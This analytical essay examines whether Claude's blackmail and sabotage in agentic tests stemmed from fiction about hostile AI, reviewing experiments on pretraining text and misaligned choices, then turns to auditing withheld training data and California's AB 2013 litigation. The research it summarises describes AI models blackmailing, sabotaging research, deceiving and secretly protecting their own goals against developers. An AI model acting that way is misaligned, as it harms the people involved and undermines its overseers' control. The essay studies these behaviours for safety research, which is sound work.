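This explanation makes two claims, that safety training left a gap and that text about AI filled it. The evidence for the gap is fairly good. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though the rate for Claude was still quite high. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the name. The result is much weaker evidence about what filled the gap under other names, which could have been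 science fiction, crime novels or habits from later training. The result also comes from the sabotage test, not the blackmail test.

To test the role of stories, the team took a base model, which has been through pretraining but not assistant training, and trained it on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it some generic chat training. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them.

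A larger set of documents had a bigger effect, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. It combined stories with articles and other text about Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Another mix of more than 300 million tokens cut the rate from over 60 to 25 per cent, and it was still falling when the team stopped adding documents.

In the experiment with 14 million tokens, the comparison model skipped the story stage. A better comparison would have been a model trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction, or on stories about admirable people. Without one, it's hard to tell whether the portrayal of AI mattered or whether the stories only conveyed the values in the constitution the team used to write them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly which features of the stories are needed.

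The researchers reject the other two hypotheses partly because misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had not been trained on the constitution documents. But that run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The run therefore couldn't show whether training on coding or other skills had encouraged blackmail.

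Some experimental models blackmailed more than 60 per cent of the time before any reinforcement learning of their own, which is stronger evidence against those hypotheses. It doesn't completely rule out later training as a source, because the chat examples used to train these models came from a production reinforcement-learning run and might have carried over some behaviour learned there.

Anthropic has Claude's pretraining corpus, so it could have searched the corpus for stories about hostile AI, used attribution methods to score documents for their influence on the blackmail answers, or trained a small model without the stories. The post describes none of these. It does describe a standard procedure of training with and without a suspect reinforcement-learning task and comparing the results, but it reports no such comparison for the pretraining text.

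The post is suitably cautious in saying that Claude "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". The scene with Hal that Grosse and colleagues traced makes this more plausible, though it influenced a different answer from a different model.

Some of the press coverage was more definite. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Leistner (2026) described a more tentative finding in Euronews, but the headline called the stories "responsible".

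Anthropic's publicity may have contributed to this. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thought the behaviour came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This claim is stronger than "most likely" and covers a broader range of text, since news reports and AI safety papers also describe AIs that resist shutdown.

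### Why a successful remedy does not identify the cause

Kutasov and colleagues found several ways to reduce misbehaviour, and most of them had nothing to do with fiction.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also explained its values | About 30 million tokens | 22% | About 3% |
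| Advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 22% | About 1% |
| Constitution documents and stories | A large set | 65% | 19% |

The first three rows are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, while the last covers only blackmail in a differently trained model, so the sizes of the reductions aren't comparable. The success of training on ethical advice doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because its corpus contained too little of it, and the success of the stories is no stronger evidence that hostile fiction was to blame.

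Training a model on good examples can change its behaviour regardless of what caused that behaviour. If a researcher trained Llama further on accurate articles about the immigrant community's taxes and it stopped making the false claim, she still wouldn't know whether the claim came from a retracted newspaper article, forum posts or text about another group.

To test Anthropic's explanation, researchers would have to change the supposed cause, the text about hostile AI in the training data. They could train a model on a corpus with that text removed, or with more of it added, and see whether misbehaviour fell or rose.

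### Pretraining with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did both. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

- **Unfiltered.** Ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- **Filtered.** The same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, and descriptions of other intelligent non-human beings in a negative light. The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data.
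- **Added negative text.** The unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens.
- **Added positive text.** The unfiltered text plus the same proportion of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions with two possible answers. One answer was misaligned, meaning that an AI choosing it would be deceiving people, seeking power or protecting itself against its developer's wishes. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developer specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

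The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with thousands of documents for each. The team wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so that it could check whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last column gives results after all four models had the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

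| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added negative text | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added positive text | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Without most of the discussion of AI in its training data, the model would have made fewer misaligned choices, by 14 percentage points before post-training and 6 points afterwards. This is about as direct an answer to a counterfactual question as anyone has for a model of this size. However, the filtered model still chose the misaligned answer nearly a third of the time, so text about AI was far from the only influence, unless the blocklist missed a great deal of it.

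The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of text about hostile AI. The blocklist removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI too, which could also have contributed to the difference.

The negative documents provide a more specific test, but their effect was small. They raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the main questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered one. Drawing on earlier research on toxic text, Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

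The positive documents had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. When Tice and colleagues also added positive documents to the filtered text, misaligned choices on the main questions fell from 31 to 4 per cent. Adding positive documents therefore worked even in a model trained on little negative text about AI. Anthropic's stories might likewise have reduced blackmail whether or not science fiction had caused it.

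Positive fiction did much worse in this study than it did at Anthropic. Tice and colleagues added stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these were far less effective than the documents matched to the questions. They suggest that much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and that a model this small may not apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions. They didn't test fiction about hostile AI on its own, so the experiment offers little support for blaming science fiction in particular.

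The results also call for caution because the models chose between two written answers, which is much easier than operating an email account, and none of them had a chance to blackmail anyone. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition. Their error bars reflect differences in prompt wording, not how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

Repeating the training would be expensive but possible. Each run, including post-training, took about 20,000 H100 processor-hours, or roughly $35,000 at the assumed rental price. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 70 times as much computing time.

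### When the text appears in training

The results for negative text depended heavily on when the models were trained on it. In the main experiment, the models trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of negative documents across pretraining and midtraining. Tice and colleagues also added 500 million tokens during midtraining, which raised misaligned choices from 45 to 67 per cent on the main questions and from 40 to 60 per cent on the held-out ones. Adding the same documents in a short stage after midtraining raised the figures to 73.5 and 68 per cent.

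These increases persisted after post-training, when both models chose the misaligned answer on the main questions more than 42 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The weak generalisation and the reversal therefore occurred only when the negative text was present throughout training. A tenth as much negative text at the end of training did more harm, which post-training didn't remove.

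In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern, with one benefit that came only from starting early. They took part of the public Dolma 3 mix, the source of Olmo 3's pretraining text, and inserted first-person comments into about 10 per cent of the documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant responded to the preceding text in light of a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55 per cent of the training text.

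The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some models were trained on the comments from the start, some only in midtraining, some in both stages and some not at all. All received the same post-training, which included new answers in the assistant's style.

On a set of moral dilemmas for AI systems, models trained with the comments from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model and about 19 points less often than a model trained with the comments only in midtraining. But adding the comments late improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests) at least as much as adding them early.

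Minder and colleagues checked that the values came from pretraining by removing every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The ordinary model never cited that article afterwards, but the model with early comments still cited excluded articles at an average of 21 per cent of its usual rate, so it must have learned about them in pretraining.

For the dilemmas, the benefit also required the team to post-train the model on answers written in the same style as the pretraining comments. It didn't appear when they used the original answers to the same prompts. An outsider who knew only that a corpus contained such comments couldn't predict how the finished assistant would behave.

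Tice and colleagues found that adding positive text late gave most of the benefit of adding it throughout, while Minder and colleagues found that comments added late had no effect on responses to the dilemmas. The studies used different added text, tests and post-training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they are a poor basis for a general rule about whether early or late text matters more.

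Even the direction of the effect can be hard to predict. If a researcher learned that Llama's corpus contained a lot of fiction about hostile AI, she couldn't tell from Tice's results whether it had made the finished assistant better or worse behaved. She would at least need to know whether Meta had concentrated that fiction near the end of training. The EU's public summaries don't show this because they cover all training stages together.

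### How much later training can override

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well a motive learned from documents survives later training. They used existing base models, the largest with 110 billion parameters, and invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit.

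They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When they tested the largest model on cases where the two conflicted, the version trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. The documents had determined how the model interpreted the ambiguous examples, as expected if Anthropic's explanation is right.

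When 164 of the example decisions, or 2 per cent, were replaced with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so someone who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

This result weakens the case against Anthropic's first two hypotheses. If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of documents, a small amount of unsuitable post-training data could have contributed to the blackmail. The comparison is imperfect because the 164 examples directly demonstrated the unwanted choice, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic trained Claude on examples of blackmail. But a developer can't rule out post-training as a cause just because it finds nothing obviously wrong with most of its examples.

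The studies also disagree about reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through it. When Baines and colleagues used it in place of example decisions, in a version without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 per cent, compared with 34 per cent after training on examples. They also cite a March 2026 OpenAI post in which Korbak and colleagues found that the effects of this kind of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught. Baines and colleagues add that they ran most conditions only once, and that developers may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

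The effect of pretraining may also depend on the behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an artificial world in which researchers controlled how much of the pretraining data showed a misaligned version of each task. They trained models to behave well, then trained them to misbehave on a single task and measured how far the misbehaviour spread. The amount of misaligned pretraining data made little difference when that task was easy, but when it was hard, more of this data made the misbehaviour spread further, with a relative measure of the spread rising from about 0.20 to 0.37.

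### From small models to Llama or Claude

These experiments make Anthropic's explanation more credible because they show that models can learn how an AI is supposed to behave from ordinary documents, and that the effect can survive post-training. They don't show that hostile fiction caused Claude's blackmail, and they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in another model.

One problem is that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Llama 3.1's largest model has 405 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as Tice's, and Meta trained it on almost 30 times as much text. Minder and colleagues found that, on the moral dilemmas, early comments beat ordinary pretraining by about 2 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 18 points in their larger model. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model might have wrongly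 concluded that the comments didn't matter. But two sizes aren't enough to predict what would happen in a model 100 times larger, especially since the team increased the model's size and its training text together.

Differences in training can matter as much as size. Tice and colleagues also gave their questions to some existing assistants. With no instructions about how to behave, Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned answer to the main questions 44 per cent of the time. OLMo 2 7B did so only 17 per cent of the time, though the Allen Institute also trained it largely on web pages, so training on web pages does not by itself explain Llama 2's higher rate. Telling Llama 2 to be helpful, honest and harmless cut its rate to 19 per cent, a bigger change than Tice and colleagues achieved by filtering out text about AI. The models differ in so many other ways that nobody could attribute Llama 2's score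 to text about hostile AI in its corpus without experimenting on that corpus.

Kutasov and colleagues chose models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so that the models couldn't have learned about it. Many articles have since described the scenario. An outsider who ran it on a recent model with undisclosed data wouldn't know whether the model had been trained on those articles, or whether they had made blackmail more or less likely.

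Outsiders can train an open-weight model on additional documents without having its original corpus, as Baines and colleagues did with Google's Gemma 3 and with GLM-4.5-Air. Someone could similarly train a Llama base model on hostile fiction and see whether blackmail increased. If it did, that would show Llama is susceptible to such stories, but the stories already in its corpus might have had no effect, or might already have had most of the effect they could. Testing their effect would require removing them and training again, which outsiders can't do without the corpus. Outsiders can't run either experiment on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

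The same limits apply to the false claim about tax. If a small model made the claim only when its corpus included forum posts confusing the community with a tax-exempt group, the researcher would know that such posts could cause the claim. To explain Llama's claim the same way, she would have to assume, without being able to check, that Meta's corpus contained similar posts, in a similar proportion, with no more text contradicting them.

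### Disclosures that would make the comparison stronger

Developers could help a good deal without publishing their corpora by reporting how much text on a disputed subject appeared in pretraining and how much in midtraining. For hostile AI, a developer could run a blocklist like Tice's and publish the share of text it flagged, with an estimate of how much of that text was negative. A researcher would then know whether the experiment's training data resembled that of the model she was trying to explain. For the claim about tax, the developer could report how much text mentioned the community, how much of that text discussed tax, and how often training repeated it.

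Checkpoints from before and after midtraining would also help. If a tendency appeared suddenly during midtraining, researchers could concentrate their search for its cause on the midtraining data, which is smaller than the pretraining data.

Descriptions of post-training matter too, because post-training determines where a model has to fall back on its pretraining. For example, Anthropic said that Claude 4's safety training contained almost no examples of tool use, a claim specific enough to test, and did so without revealing any documents.

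The most valuable disclosure would be the results of an experiment by the developer. Anthropic could train pairs of small models on samples of Claude's corpus, one with stories about hostile AI and one without, and give both models in each pair the same post-training. If the runs cost roughly as much as Tice's, a pair would take about $70,000 of computing time. Training pairs at several sizes would cost more but would show whether the effect grew or shrank with scale. Outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's filtering and reporting, and a result from small models might not hold for Claude. But the experiment would test the supposed cause on Claude's own data, which neither Anthropic's successful remedies nor experiments on other corpora can do.

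## Auditing a model whose training data is withheld

If a developer reports an experiment on its own corpus, outsiders have to trust the result unless someone independent can check it. An auditor might be able to check it, because a contract or law can give her more access than the public has, but the kind of access determines what she can honestly certify.

### What an auditor can certify

Suppose a hospital is considering buying the assistant that makes the false claim about tax, and hires an auditor to explain why it does so. In every row below, she can question the assistant, and the only other access she has is what is listed in that row.

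| Access | What she can certify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the assistant makes the claim on the prompts she tried, and whether it can recite a given text | Why it makes the claim, and what it does on other prompts |
| Weights | Which internal features produce the claim, and how probable the model finds any wording of it | Where those features came from |
| Documentation | What the developer says it used, and whether its statements agree with each other | Whether the statements are true and complete |
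| Search over the corpus | Whether a particular text is there, and in how many copies | Anything she didn't think to search for |
| Full corpus | The share of each source, and content that nobody expected | Which documents caused the claim |
| Right to retrain | Whether a comparable model still makes the claim without the suspect documents | Whether the result holds at full size, if she can only afford small models |

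Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, including access to its weights and to information about how the developer built it. For tracing a model's behavior to its origin, being able to search the training data helps much more than reading documentation about it. An auditor who has only the documentation can confirm what the developer said, but not whether it is true.

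Even the full corpus contains only the text that remained after filtering, so if a filter removed the community's own newspapers, she would need the raw collection to find out. She would also need a way to verify that the corpus is the one the model was trained on, because a developer could delete the embarrassing parts before handing over a copy.

### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

The best-known case of outsiders finding something serious in an open dataset involves LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It is a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned web images, drawn from Common Crawl. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of the list.

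In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime, so he couldn't simply download everything and look. He worked roughly like this:

1. LAION had published a score for each image, estimating how likely it was to be unsafe. Thiel used the scores to pick out candidates.
2. He submitted the candidates' links to services that compare images with databases of known abuse images. They use PhotoDNA, a fingerprint that stays much the same if someone resizes or slightly edits a picture.
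3. He searched for other entries that resembled the confirmed matches.
4. Outside organisations with the legal authority to examine such material, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, checked candidates for him.

He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Many of the links were dead by then, so the original number was probably higher.

LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Thiel's findings. People who held the old list could use the new one to clean their copies. These steps did not change the models that developers had already trained.

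Thiel depended on the list at every stage. If LAION had kept it private, an outsider could only have tried to make an image generator produce illegal pictures. That would have been a crime in many places, and it wouldn't have proved anything about the training data, because a generator can combine things it learned from separate, lawful images. A developer with a closed dataset can run Thiel's checks itself, but outsiders have to trust its account of the results.

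Checking a sample wouldn't have been enough either. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, so a random sample of 100,000 entries would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of including any suspect entries. A single retracted article among billions of web pages is rarer still. To find something that rare, an auditor has to be able to search the whole corpus.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, cites Thiel's report in a court brief defending AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. The group argues that parents care whether a chatbot's developer trained it on datasets known to contain such material. This is a good argument for naming datasets, but a weaker one for the summaries developers have published, since parents can't look up a dataset described only as "publicly available".

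### Why developers keep their data secret

Developers give several reasons for secrecy, and they don't all justify the same amount of it.

Developers most openly cite competition as their reason for withholding training data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that "training data is technology". *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, contains the fullest version of this argument. xAI claims trade secrets in its datasets' sources and sizes and in its methods for cleaning them. In its example, most developers might take court rulings from the courts' own websites, while a few gain an advantage by also using less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia. xAI argues that rivals who learned its sources would rush to acquire the ones they lacked. They could also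 use the sizes to work out what was missing from their own training, and the cleaning methods to work out what xAI believed improved a model most.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI argues that this proves less than xAI needs, because a company with a clever new filtering method can disclose that it filters text without revealing the method. That seems right for a summary, but the argument doesn't extend to the full corpus or the exact mixture, since disclosing those would help a competitor.

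A company could let an auditor inspect its training data without showing it to competitors. xAI says it protects its datasets from its own staff with confidentiality agreements, access limited to the datasets each employee needs, and permissions that expire when a project ends. It could give an auditor access on the same terms.

Developers talk less about legal risk. When The Verge asked Sutskever whether he could say definitively that OpenAI's data contained no pirated material, he didn't reply. Authors' lawsuits against Meta and Anthropic showed that the risk is real, and a developer that discloses more than its rivals may be the first to be sued.

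Secrecy doesn't remove the risk of lawsuits, and some of that risk falls on other people. Legal Advocates notes that businesses in regulated industries may be liable for using a model built on infringing or private data. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have offered to cover copyright claims against some customers, which reduces those customers' financial risk but doesn't help them explain the model. Fear of lawsuits is also a poor reason for withholding data from a regulator, whose job is partly to find out whether a company broke the law.

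Personal data is a better reason not to publish a corpus. Pages scattered across the web become much easier to search once someone collects them in one place, and a page its owner has deleted would stay in every copy. But secrecy protects people only from other readers of the corpus, and it doesn't help them find out that a developer has their data. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B after checking less than 0.0001 per cent of it. Nobody could have told those families if the dataset had been closed. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to keep the text off the internet but let inspectors search it.

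The last reason for withholding training data is the risk of misuse. OpenAI cited "safety implications" as well as competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4's training. A public corpus might contain instructions for making weapons, and a precise list of sources could show an attacker which websites to tamper with before the next crawl.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, makes the opposite argument. It says that removing certain kinds of text is probably the best safeguard against people using a model to build biological or chemical weapons, and that without data transparency nobody outside can tell whether a developer has done it. Whether filtering is the best safeguard is debatable, but the second claim is hard to dispute. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models,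 and outsiders have no direct way to check. Hattingh makes a similar point about tampering, since information about sources can also help defenders judge how exposed a model is. To check a filter, an auditor could search the training data for a confidential list of dangerous papers and report only how many remained.

Three of these reasons support keeping the corpus off the internet, and the fourth mostly supports keeping it from people who might sue. None is a convincing reason to refuse a confidential search.

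### xAI's challenge to the California law

AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of training data, which is much less than a search, but xAI still sued over the requirement. It filed its complaint against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, in its view, revealed no secrets. It then asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

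xAI made three claims. The trade-secret claim relies on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, under which the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. A trade secret can count as property, and publishing it destroys it. The second claim is that the law breaches the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. The third is that the law is too vague, because it never defines "dataset" or how detailed a "high-level" summary must be.

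Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains his reasons in detail. He agreed that xAI faced a real enough threat of enforcement to bring the case, and that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had mostly described what AI companies generally do. It hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

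xAI risks revealing a secret by describing it specifically enough to win in court. Courts can reduce that risk with measures such as sealed filings, so it doesn't make the case unwinnable. xAI's position was also weakened because OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. How hard it is for a state to defend a law that compels speech depends on the test the court applies:

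- **Strict scrutiny**, which xAI wanted, requires a compelling public interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, which Bernal applied, requires a substantial interest and a law that advances it without going further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product, and asks mainly whether they are reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

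Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because people could use them to decide which model to use. He found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from facts about its datasets. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, since there was still little evidence on whether the law went too far, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

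As for vagueness, PPC Land reports that he noticed xAI using the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without any apparent difficulty.

xAI's position on consumers is also hard to square with the rest of its motion. xAI told the court that people care how a model performs, not about technical details of its data. It also told the court that what sets one company's model apart "depends in large part on the unique data it has acquired". If that is true, anyone who wants to know why Grok makes the claim about tax and Claude doesn't has good reason to ask about the data.

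xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises both sides' arguments on appeal. xAI now says that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replies that the company still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish, and that the summaries help people judge where a model's biases and limitations might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supports the state. Its Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page describes a brief in favour of relaxed review for laws that provide accurate information about commercial products.

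Three Ninth Circuit judges heard xAI's challenge to California's AI disclosure law on 18 November 2026. They appeared sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had published no decision, and developers still had to post summaries of their training data.

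The court is deciding only whether to grant xAI temporary relief, but its reasoning could have much wider effects. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a broad ruling for xAI on speech grounds would threaten safety-disclosure laws in California, Illinois and New York. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten those laws less. If California wins, the state keeps the right to demand a summary (the documentation row of the table), but the auditor gains nothing new.

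### Checking data without publishing it

An auditor could learn much more than that row describes even if the developer doesn't publish its corpus. Several methods allow this, and they differ in how much the developer reveals and how much the auditor has to trust the developer.

The developer could offer a **search service** that indexes the corpus and answers queries about it. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace shows that this is practical for trillions of tokens, though it also displays the matching documents. A closed developer could return only the number of copies and the training stage in which they appeared. The auditor could then learn how many copies of the retracted article the model was trained on, which no membership test can reveal. She would still have to trust the developer to index everything and answer honestly.

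**A membership filter.** A Bloom filter is a compact record of which documents are in a set, and it doesn't store the documents. At ten bits per page, a filter for the 9.7 billion web pages left after the Allen Institute deduplicated its collection for Olmo 3 would take up about 12 gigabytes.

1. The developer starts with a row of 97 billion bits, all set to 0.
2. It runs each page through seven hash functions. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Here each number is a position in the row, and the developer sets the bit at that position to 1.
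3. To check an article, the auditor works out its seven positions. If any of those bits is 0, the article isn't in the set. If all seven are 1, it probably is.

The filter accepts every page that is in the set, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't. To build it, the developer sets bits 67.9 billion times, often setting the same bit more than once. The chance that a given bit is still 0 afterwards is e to the power of −0.7, or 49.7 per cent, so 50.3 per cent of the bits are 1. The filter accepts an absent page only if all seven of the page's positions are 1, which has a probability of 0.503 to the power of 7, or about 0.8 per cent. The filter takes up about 12 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop. Doubling both the number of bits and the number of hash functions would reduce the error rate to about 0.007 per cent.

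If the auditor checks 1,000 articles, of which 100 were in the corpus, the smaller filter accepts all 100 and about 7 of the other 900. So 93 per cent of the articles it accepts were in the corpus, compared with about 30 per cent of those flagged by the membership test that used an exact twin of the model.

A filter can't count copies, and it can only find exact matches, because changing a comma gives seven different positions. Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme dealt with the exact-match problem in *Data Portraits* (2023) by storing short strings of text instead of whole documents, and built such filters for public datasets including the Pile.

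If a developer published a filter, a competitor could run all of Common Crawl through it and find out which pages the developer had kept, which is close to what xAI says it wants to protect. A stranger could also test guesses about somebody's private information. A cautious developer would keep the filter on its own server and limit the number of queries, which would make the filter much like a search service.

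An auditor can inspect withheld data in a secure room. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, the two sides agreed in September 2024 that the plaintiffs' representatives could inspect training data at OpenAI's office, on a computer with no internet connection. The representatives had to leave their phones outside. They could take notes but couldn't copy any of the data into their notes.

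This is the most flexible method, because inspectors can read the documents and follow up on whatever they find. It is also slow and depends on the host. In November 2024, The New York Times and the Daily News, which were also suing OpenAI, told the court that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of the results. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure. It blamed the loss on a change the newspapers had requested to the machine.

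People who inspect training data often can't publish what they find. xAI's complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, cites court orders in cases against OpenAI and Perplexity that classified training data as "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only". An auditor bound by such an order might find the source of the tax claim but be unable to tell the hospital.

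**Cryptographic commitments** let outsiders detect whether a developer has edited the corpus before they inspect it. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single 32-byte number is left. It publishes that number when it trains the model. Changing any document would change the number, so the developer can't quietly swap the corpus later. To prove that an article was in the committed set, the developer supplies the article and the other hash needed at each level of pairing. For 9.7 billion documents there are 34 levels, so these hashes take up about one kilobyte.

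A commitment fixes the list of documents, but the developer could have trained on a different corpus. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and checkpoints saved during training. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and checks whether the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. Small differences are normal because processors don't always round numbers in the same way. Another check needs less computation. Models are usually a little better at predicting text they have just been trained on, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that supposedly came immediately before it.

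Spot checks like these are better at catching a wholesale substitution than a small one. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and hid some extra documents in one interval, a verifier who reran the training for 20 intervals would have a 2 per cent chance of including that one. The verifier also has to see the data, so the checks would have to take place in a secure room or on hardware both sides trust.

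In theory, a developer could avoid even that with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many steps, so this won't be practical soon.

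As far as the public record shows, outsiders have seen a frontier developer's corpus only in a secure room, and only because of lawsuits. Search services and membership filters work on open corpora, where auditors need them least. Choi and colleagues tested their checks on small language models. No frontier developer appears to have published a commitment to its training data, although the commitment itself would require very few resources and reveal almost nothing.

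### Who can compel access

In Europe the main authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers have to keep. This documentation is more detailed than the public summary and covers the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected and cleaned it, the number of data points, and how the provider checked for unsuitable sources and bias. An official could learn from it about a filter that the public summary leaves out.

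If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself and to appoint independent experts to help. It can request access through the developer's service or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention training data. The omission looks significant because the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, explicitly give authorities full access to training datasets where they need it. A court might still read "technical means" broadly enough to cover training data, but nobody has tested that.

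The Commission's August 2026 requests about copyright asked companies to answer questions but didn't ask for a copy of their training data. The replies are confidential, so the hospital's auditor probably wouldn't learn where the tax claim came from even if an official did.

Britain's Information Commissioner has stronger inspection powers, but only over personal data. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can order a company to answer questions, admit inspectors, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch how it handles personal data. A 2025 law added the power to make a company pay for a report by an approved expert. In principle, these powers extend to a training corpus that contains people's names and posts.

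The Commissioner published a report on ten developers in October 2026. The office checks whether companies handle personal data lawfully, so an inspector might ask whether the corpus included forum users' posts and what the legal basis was for using them. She would have less reason to ask whether the model had learned something false about a community's taxes from those posts. Data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, but it protects identifiable individuals, and the tax claim is about a group.

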